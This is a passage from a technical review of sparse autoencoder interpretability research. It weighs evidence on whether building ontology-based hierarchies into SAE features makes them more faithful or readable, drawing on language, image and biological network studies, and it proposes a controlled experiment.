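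The maps' answers at different levels also sometimes contradict each other in ways an ontology would rule out. For a dolphin, the maps correctly gave Cetacea (the group of whales and dolphins), but then gave "fish" instead of "mammal" at the next level. For Leping, a Chinese city, they incorrectly gave India, then correctly gave Eastern Asia.

### Clusters and links among SAE features

An SAE may not preserve a hierarchy that exists in the activations. Park and colleagues point out that features for animal, mammal and bird would have similar directions, which makes them hard to separate, while the offsets between them would be easier to tell apart. Sparsity encourages an SAE to merge the offset with the parent, as in absorption. Grandien and colleagues found that the features of image SAEs generally offered a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that absorption systematically made those hierarchies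 worse.

The encoder also limits what a single feature can represent. No single ReLU feature can isolate "medium" when it lies between "small" and "large", but several features together sometimes can. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and proves when a combination of features can pick it out. If the three sizes are at positions 1, 2 and 3, a feature active above 1.5 and another active below 2.5 are both active only on "medium". In such a case, one node of the ontology corresponds to a combination of features, and the node's name would be wrong for any one of them.

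*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), an early study of real features, found organisation on a larger scale. It used a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 16,000 features and grouped those that tended to be active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. Features in the same group also tended to have similar decoder vectors, far more than chance would allow. One measure of this agreement was 954 standard deviations above its value for shuffled groups, and another was 74 standard deviations above its value for random directions.

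Such figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the pattern is, because with thousands of features even a modest pattern falls far outside the random range. The groups also matched broad types of text, whereas WordNet doesn't sort concepts by the kind of document they appear in. With two groups, one was for code and mathematics and the other for English. With three, English split mainly into short messages and dialogue, and long scientific papers.

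At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms, in which the same offset turns man into woman and king into queen. Their first search among SAE features found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, they found that irrelevant differences, such as word length, had distorted the parallelograms. Removing these differences made the parallelograms much clearer. An offset that means the same thing for different words may therefore exist in the model without being visible in a list of SAE features.

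*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) classifies individual links between features. Of 916 links within a core group of 51 features, it counts 99.6% as predictive, meaning that one feature helps predict where another is active without being a more general version of it. This fits the sceptics' view, but the test for a taxonomic link is strict, because the two features must share at least half of their top eight examples. A "dog" feature whose top examples all say "dog" would share none with a "corgi" feature whose top examples all say "corgi", so a genuine parent and child could fail the test.

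### The same class in two ontologies

O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAE features directly with formal ontologies. They used 16 ontologies about academic conferences, with 867 classes in total. Experts had matched 174 pairs of equivalent classes, such as "Author" in two different ontologies.

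For each class, the researchers wrote a short and a long English description from its entry, such as "Author is a SuperClassOf Presenter and hasRelatedPaper Paper". They translated these into French and Chinese, ran each version through Gemma 2 2B, and recorded which SAE features were active at each of 26 layers. To remove features tied to one language's words or grammar, they combined two languages by keeping only the features active in both versions and averaging their strengths. For example, a feature with a strength of 57.1 in English and 21.1 in Chinese would have an average of 39.1.

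They then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of classes and correlated it with whether the mappings listed each pair as equivalent. Since only 174 of about 95,000 comparisons were matches, they sampled an equal number of non-matches.

| Description | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

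Averaging helped in every case, though hardly at all for the long descriptions in French. Even the highest correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation. O'Reilly and colleagues also did not compare the results with simple word overlap, which could explain part of the match when both descriptions contain "Author". Three features that remained after averaging for "Author" had automatic explanations about the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N", none of which suggests authorship. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations don't fit intuitively.

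The study tests whether equivalent classes activate similar features, not whether a child class activates its parent's feature. Two "Author" classes could activate identical features even in an SAE with no hierarchy.

The evidence for a hierarchy thus gets weaker from unembedding vectors to activations to SAE features, which are what an ontology prior would act on. Unembedding vectors for single words follow WordNet clearly, and shuffled controls don't account for the pattern. Activations in context contain much of the same information, at least when the prompt is written to elicit it. SAE features cluster by topic and type of text, but these studies don't show that they form a taxonomy. A direct test would measure how often the best feature for each WordNet parent is active in ordinary text that mentions specific things under that parent, such as corgis and greyhounds. Repeating the test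 with a shuffled WordNet would show how much of the agreement depends on the real links.

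## Whether added structure makes features easier to read

Building a hierarchy into an SAE may not make its features easier to understand, even if the language model's activations contain one. A fair test compares SAEs with and without the added structure that match in size, sparsity and reconstruction quality, because a larger or less sparse SAE could look better for reasons unrelated to structure. If the structure comes from an ontology, the test also has to show that the ontology's facts matter, since any graph of the same shape might help just as much.

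### Asking people to find the intruder

Researchers once judged topic models mainly by how well they predicted held-out text. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested readability directly with a word-intrusion task, in which people pick the word that doesn't belong with the others. In "seizure, epilepsy, fracture, convulsion, spasm, anticonvulsant", most people would pick "fracture". The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. Girrbach and Akata later gave the same kind of task to a language model.

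Chang and colleagues found that topic models with better predictions could have topics that people found harder to interpret, so predictive fit was a poor measure of readability. An SAE's reconstruction error may be a poor measure of it too.

The task also works for features, with texts in place of words. But it only measures whether a feature's examples have something recognisable in common, and readability also includes being able to predict when the feature will be active. A dog feature that is inactive on texts about corgis would pass easily, because its strongest examples are all about dogs.

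### Explanation scores from language models

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually let language models write the explanations and test them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical procedure:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description.
2. A second copy of the model sees the description and 100 other texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't.
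3. It predicts which texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so chance is 0.5.

This tests prediction, but mostly on easy cases. Suppose 1% of texts are about dogs, a fifth of those are about corgis, and absorption has left the dog feature inactive on corgis. Only about 0.2% of the texts that don't activate the feature are about corgis, so a random sample of 50 of them has a 90% chance of including no corgi texts. The description "dogs" would then get a perfect score, although it is wrong for a fifth of texts about dogs. If the researchers included ten corgi texts among the 50, the score would drop to 0.90.

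*Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites earlier findings that automated scores agree closely with human assessments. This agreement is a reason to trust the language models' judgement, but people shown the same random texts would also miss the corgis.

The scores also depend on which models write and judge the explanations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the 100 most important features of an SAE for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. It measured AUROC, the chance that the judge ranks a random active text above a random inactive one. The AUROC was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the explanations and a Mistral model judged them, and 0.669 when the models swapped roles. This difference of 0.118 is far larger than those Luo and colleagues found between their HSAE and flat SAEs, which were at most 0.015. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance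 in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in the test data.

Repeating the test on fresh texts helps remove results that were due to chance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) did this for explanations of single weights in language models. A few percent of the weights in ordinary dense models seemed interpretable on one held-out test. Almost none passed repeated tests, while many weights in the sparse models still did.

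### Readable features in random networks

Features can be readable even if the model has learned nothing, as Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled a small model's weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B explain them. Llama then judged whether the tokens highlighted in a text matched the explanation.

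In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were much lower, near chance, in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Unlike the control, a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time it appears, which may be enough for an SAE to find single-word features.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how many different tokens activate a feature. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that is active on one token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models. The explanation scores didn't reflect this difference, though the problem was less severe in small models, where trained versions scored visibly higher.

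This matters for hierarchies because their main benefit should be good general features, such as "dog", and a feature does not score higher for being general. Muchane and colleagues cite this result to explain why they tested the H-SAE on absorption and duplicate features instead of using general explanation scores.

Later work has mostly confirmed the warning. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of SAE tests, compared SAEs for a trained Pythia-1B with SAEs for one with random weights. The trained model's SAEs had only slightly better explanation scores, but they did much better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a concept such as sentiment. The random model's SAEs did better on one of the editing tests.

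Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE. They froze the decoder vectors at random values, froze the encoder vectors the same way, or required each decoder vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. With the third restriction, one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary version.

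The third restriction still leaves room for learning. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ is a perpendicular direction worth learning, the vector $0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$ is allowed. Its cosine with $\mathbf{t}$ is 0.6, while two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active. Keeping the encoder fixed gives a stricter baseline for readability, and only about 30% of features then scored above 0.7.

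A causal test of a feature's name has to change that feature alone. Korznikov and colleagues used a benchmark that copies feature activations from one word to another, for example so that a model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, and those with completely random decoder vectors still scored 0.57 to 0.62. Random vectors can score this high because the test involves learning which of many features to copy, and a large enough set of random directions can be combined to produce almost any change.

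They also trained four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. A Matryoshka SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of the features, while a flat TopK SAE recovered 43%. This shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. It is not a fair comparison of structured and flat SAEs, though, because the artificial features were independent and so had no hierarchy for the Matryoshka SAE to find.

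### What a good hierarchy of features should do

Grandien and colleagues made the broadest comparison of structured SAEs so far. They set out the requirements a feature hierarchy should meet, then found a way to measure each one without human labels.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature represents one understandable concept | Average similarity between the images that activate it (specificity) |
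| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links on which the child has the higher specificity (abstractness score) |
| Siblings resemble one another | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| An active child implies an active parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | How often the parent's activation is at least as high when both are active |
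| A parent often appears in a more specific form | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and child grow stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

Specificity is an average over pairs of images, in which strongly activating images count for more. If $\tilde{a}_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $e_i$ is the vector for that image, then

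$$s = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{a}_j \cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{a}_j}$$

A feature for corgis should score higher on specificity than one for animals, because pictures of corgis look more alike. Grandien and colleagues checked the measure on ImageNet's human-built class hierarchy, where the child class scored as more specific than its parent on 94% of the links.

They trained six types of SAE on about two million captioned images from the web, using vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They also used image activations from Gemma 4 E2B, a recent small Google model, with a smaller set of images. Three of the types were the flat TopK SAE, the H-SAE and the EWG-SAE. Two were Matryoshka designs, one with nested dictionaries and one that reconstructs each image at several levels of sparsity. The sixth, MP-SAE, picks features one at a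 time to explain what the previous ones left over.

All six SAEs had about 6,140 features, with 64 active on each image. Only the H-SAE has explicit parent and child features. For the others, the researchers linked two features if at least about 90% of the second's activity occurred when the first was also active, then removed noisy groups and redundant links.

### What the comparison found

The table gives the size of each hierarchy on CLIP and the share of variance each SAE left unexplained, averaged over three training runs.

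| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Unexplained, CLIP (%) | Unexplained, DINOv2 (%) | Unexplained, Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 11.0 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 13.6 | 30.4 | 18.5 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 10.7 | 22.2 | 21.5 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 11.2 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 14.5 |
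| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 11.5 | 26.5 | 21.7 |

The flat SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its features formed a sensible hierarchy, mostly two levels deep, in which children were usually more specific than their parents and siblings resembled one another. It was weaker on how strongly and how often parents and children activated together. The method of building the graph slightly inflates its scores. For example, a dog feature that never activates on corgis can't meet the 90% threshold for being the parent of a corgi feature, so the pair is left out of the hierarchy and doesn't lower the scores.

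MP-SAE reconstructed the images best but produced no hierarchy on CLIP. Chang and colleagues found something similar for topic models, where a better fit didn't mean better topics.

Of the hierarchies built after training, the one from the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity was the largest and the only one with many features at deeper levels. Its parent and child features were also active together more consistently. However, about 1,700 of its features were active on mostly the same images as their closest sibling, so some of the extra depth probably consists of near-duplicates, and a reader would have to work out whether they differ in any way that matters. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries mostly learned broad features, and its child features were no more specific than chance would predict. EWG-SAE was no better than the flat SAE and often slightly worse.

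H-SAE did worst on meaning. By design, it scored well on whether parents and children were active together, but its features had specificity close to that of random images. Its abstractness score was near zero, compared with 0.5 for random links, meaning that children were almost always less coherent than their parents. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most strongly activated one of its children had nothing obvious in common.

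### Soft absorption

None of the designs got rid of soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as its child gets stronger. The geometry of the corgi example shows how this can happen without any reconstruction error. Suppose an image contains "dog" at strength 1 and what distinguishes corgis at strength $c$, so its vector is $\mathbf{p} + c\,\mathbf{d}$. If the corgi feature has taken on 30% of the dog direction, the SAE can write this as

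$$\mathbf{p} + c\,\mathbf{d} = (1 - 0.3c)\,\mathbf{p} + c\,(\mathbf{d} + 0.3\,\mathbf{p})$$

As $c$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the dog feature's activation falls from 0.85 to 0.55, even though the image is no less doglike. Someone who read the activation as the strength of evidence for "dog" would wrongly conclude that the evidence had weakened. Tests that record only whether a feature is on or off would not detect this drop.

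In every SAE with a hierarchy, the correlation between parents and their strongest children was positive on average but negative for a substantial number of parents. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents could be more useful than a sparser one without them. That would mean giving up the usual practice of treating fewer active features as better.

### Why the results for images and language differ

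Muchane and colleagues concluded that the H-SAE greatly improved reconstruction on language and moderately improved the interpretability of its general features. Several differences between the studies help explain why the H-SAE looked so much worse on images.

The language experiments favored the H-SAE because it could use twice as many features at once as the flat SAE. When Grandien and colleagues allowed both SAEs 64 features at once, the H-SAE reconstructed slightly to moderately worse on all three image models. The language examples have a similar problem. On a text about television ratings, an H-SAE had a specific feature for the ratings company Nielsen under a general one for ratings, while the flat SAE had only general features. But that H-SAE had 16 specific features for each general one, and a flat SAE with the same total number of features might well have had one for Nielsen too.

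The image and language hierarchies also had very different shapes. For images, the H-SAE had 361 general features, 32 of which were active at once, so the average one was active on about 9% of images. A feature active that often can hardly be as specific as "dog". For language, the largest version had about 16,000 general features, and again 32 were active at once, or 0.2% of them. Grandien and colleagues attribute the result to the training methods, because the pattern was similar for all three image models, but they used the same 361 general features each time. A version with more general features and fewer children might have done better.

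The two studies also measured different things. The main fault that the image study found was in the specific features, and the language study gave only examples of those. Nobody has yet run the full set of measures on text.

Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that no people judged the features in the image comparison either. The comparison uses similarity between image vectors in place of human judgement, but CLIP's vectors place swimming pools near billiards tables. Only one of the earlier evaluations they review included a user study, and it evaluated feature graphs for images.

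### Neural networks wired by biological ontologies

Biology offers better evidence on whether the content of an ontology matters. Since 2018, researchers have built "visible" neural networks, in which each hidden unit stands for a named gene, process or pathway (a group of molecules that work together). In the usual design, described in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, the weight $W_{ji}$ from term $i$ to term $j$ is learned if $i$ is a child of $j$ in the ontology, and fixed at zero otherwise.

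The best-known example is DCell, a neural network whose structure follows the Gene Ontology and which predicts how deleting genes affects yeast growth. According to *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, it performs about as well as an unconstrained network. A biologist can also look for the parts of the cell whose units respond strongly to a deletion.

VEGA is closer to an SAE because it is an autoencoder. According to *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, each entry of VEGA's code stands for a known set of genes, and gene annotations determine the decoder's connections. This resembles the matrix $P$ in Graph-Sparse LDA, where a concept-word can produce only related terms. Two other autoencoders, expiMap and OntoVAE, also build biological knowledge into their connections. *Deep GONet* uses a softer constraint,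 a regularisation term that favours connections in the Gene Ontology, much as an ontology penalty would in an SAE.

*Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on visible neural networks, 54 of which compared them with neural networks that didn't use biological knowledge. An ordinary dense network is a weak control because it differs from the visible one in both the number of connections and their meaning. A better control has the same number of connections as the visible network but makes them biologically wrong.

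### Real pathways against random ones

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) ran that control on 15 published models in *Sparsity is All You Need*. They replaced each model's biological connections with random ones, keeping the number of connections per unit the same, and trained both versions on 20 random splits of the data. The table shows six of the models, and higher scores are better. The last column gives a range where a model had several kinds of connection to randomise.

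| Model | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Cancer state | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| BINN | Disease type from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937–0.958 |
| AutoSurv | Cancer survival | Concordance | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| pathDNN | Drug response | $R^2$ | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | Concordance | 0.632 | 0.645 |

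The real pathways did not give significantly better predictions in any of the 15 models. In the last three, the random ones were significantly better, though not by much. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because Caranzano and colleagues tried 30 different randomisations on five of the models and got similar results. The random versions also used settings chosen for the real ones, which should have put them at a slight disadvantage.

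Not all studies agree. Selby and colleagues cite a study of P-NET by Pedersen and colleagues in which random connections clearly reduced performance, whereas Caranzano and colleagues found no significant difference for the same model. The 15 models don't include DCell, VEGA, expiMap or OntoVAE, so the result may not apply to those networks.

Caranzano and colleagues also argue that real pathways did not make the models more interpretable. Among DeepKEGG's 100 most important inputs, 21 had known links to tumours in the version with real pathways and 20 in the random version. But this comparison covers only the genes that the models relied on. A gene's label is correct however the network is wired, whereas a pathway unit's label is correct only if the unit's inputs come from that pathway. In a random network, a unit called "DNA repair" may receive input from unrelated genes, which would make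 its label false. Two networks can therefore predict equally well and pick out the same genes while only one has accurately labelled units, so researchers can't use predictive accuracy to check the labels.

Even when a network uses the real ontology, the names of its units should be interpreted with caution. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained P-NET repeatedly and found that the importance of its units varied from run to run. Biases in the underlying biological knowledge also affected the rankings. Some terms can therefore look important partly because of their place in the network. A shuffled ontology with the same shape would help detect this, since a position that ranks highly whatever term is assigned to it probably does so because of the graph's structure.

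### What shuffling should change in an SAE

The same control would work for an SAE, as long as labels tie its features to particular concepts. *Integration of anatomy ontology data with protein–protein interaction networks* used two kinds of randomised network. Some were completely random, while in others each gene kept its original number of annotations but received random ones. The second control is more informative because it changes the content but keeps more of the original structure.

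The tree norm penalises each feature together with its descendants, which leads to a concrete prediction. Suppose the norm uses the largest activation in each group, and the shuffle moves "corgi" from under "dog" to under "chair". On a text about a corgi, the SAE can use separate dog and corgi features, each active at 1, or one merged feature in the corgi slot, active at 1.414.

| Penalty | Separate features | Merged feature |
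|---|---|---|
| L1, no links | 2 | 1.414 |
| Tree norm, corgi under dog | 2 | 2.828 |
| Tree norm, corgi under chair | 3 | 2.828 |

The separate features have the lower penalty when the parent is right, but with the wrong parent "dog" adds a full unit, and the merged feature again has the lower penalty. The real ontology should therefore reduce absorption in the slots, while the shuffled one, which has the same shape, should not. If an experiment found equal improvements from both, the cause would have to be something other than the facts in the ontology.

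### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would train five SAEs on the same activations from one language model:

- a flat SAE without labels;
- an SAE that learns its own hierarchy;
- an SAE with labelled slots and a penalty based on the real ontology;
- the same SAE with a shuffled ontology;
- a flat SAE with the same labelled slots but no links.

The last three need identical labels for general and specific concepts, and the shuffle should change only the links in the penalty. If the shuffle also changed the labels, the "dog" slot would learn from texts about chairs, and a poor result would show only that wrong labels do harm. The flat SAE with labels is essential because labels alone may account for most of the benefit, as they seemed to in TaxoSAE for reading concepts.

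All five SAEs should have the same number of features, counting every level of a hierarchy. Matching sparsity is harder, because an SAE that keeps its "dog" feature active on corgis needs two active features, while an SAE whose "corgi" feature absorbs "dog" needs only one. The researchers could train each SAE at several levels of sparsity and compare them at equal numbers of active features and equal reconstruction error. Where they can't match both, they could report the full trade-off between the two.

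People would then see a feature's description, a few examples and its nearest relatives, and predict whether the feature is active on new texts. For the flat SAEs, the relatives would come from a graph built after training, so that all the displays look the same and people can't tell which method they are judging. The new texts should include difficult cases, which for "dog" would be rare breeds, wolves, hot dogs and texts that mention a dog only in passing. Some features should come from outside the ontology, in case the structured SAE makes the features in its slots clearer but the others less clear.

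The number of judgements is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, each SAE needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.20)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

independent predictions. Predictions about the same feature aren't independent. With ten texts per feature and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 2,070 predictions, or roughly 207 features per SAE.

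For the causal tests, the researchers would again remove and replace one feature at a time, with random directions as one baseline. They should also repeat the whole comparison on a copy of the language model with random weights. If readability improves there too, that gain comes from the text or the labels, not from anything the model has learned.

| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| The real ontology beats both the shuffled one and the flat SAE with labels | Bind features to a given ontology |
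| The real ontology and the flat SAE with labels do equally well, and both beat the unlabelled SAEs | Use labelled slots, but leave out the links |
| The real and shuffled ontologies do equally well, and both beat the flat SAE with labels | Use some kind of structure, whatever concepts it links |
| The learned hierarchy does best | Learn the hierarchy from the activations |
| The unlabelled flat SAE, with its graph added afterwards, does as well as the rest | Keep the flat dictionary and organise it after training |
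| The real ontology helps people predict activity but fails the causal tests | Reject word ontologies as a guide to the model |

The last two results could occur alongside some of the others. For instance, the real ontology might help with animals and diseases, where people agree on the categories, but not with features that track position or spelling. The analysis should therefore report each kind of concept separately. It should also separate slots from free features, because a high average could hide the fact that a few slots are very clear while thousands of other features have become harder to read.
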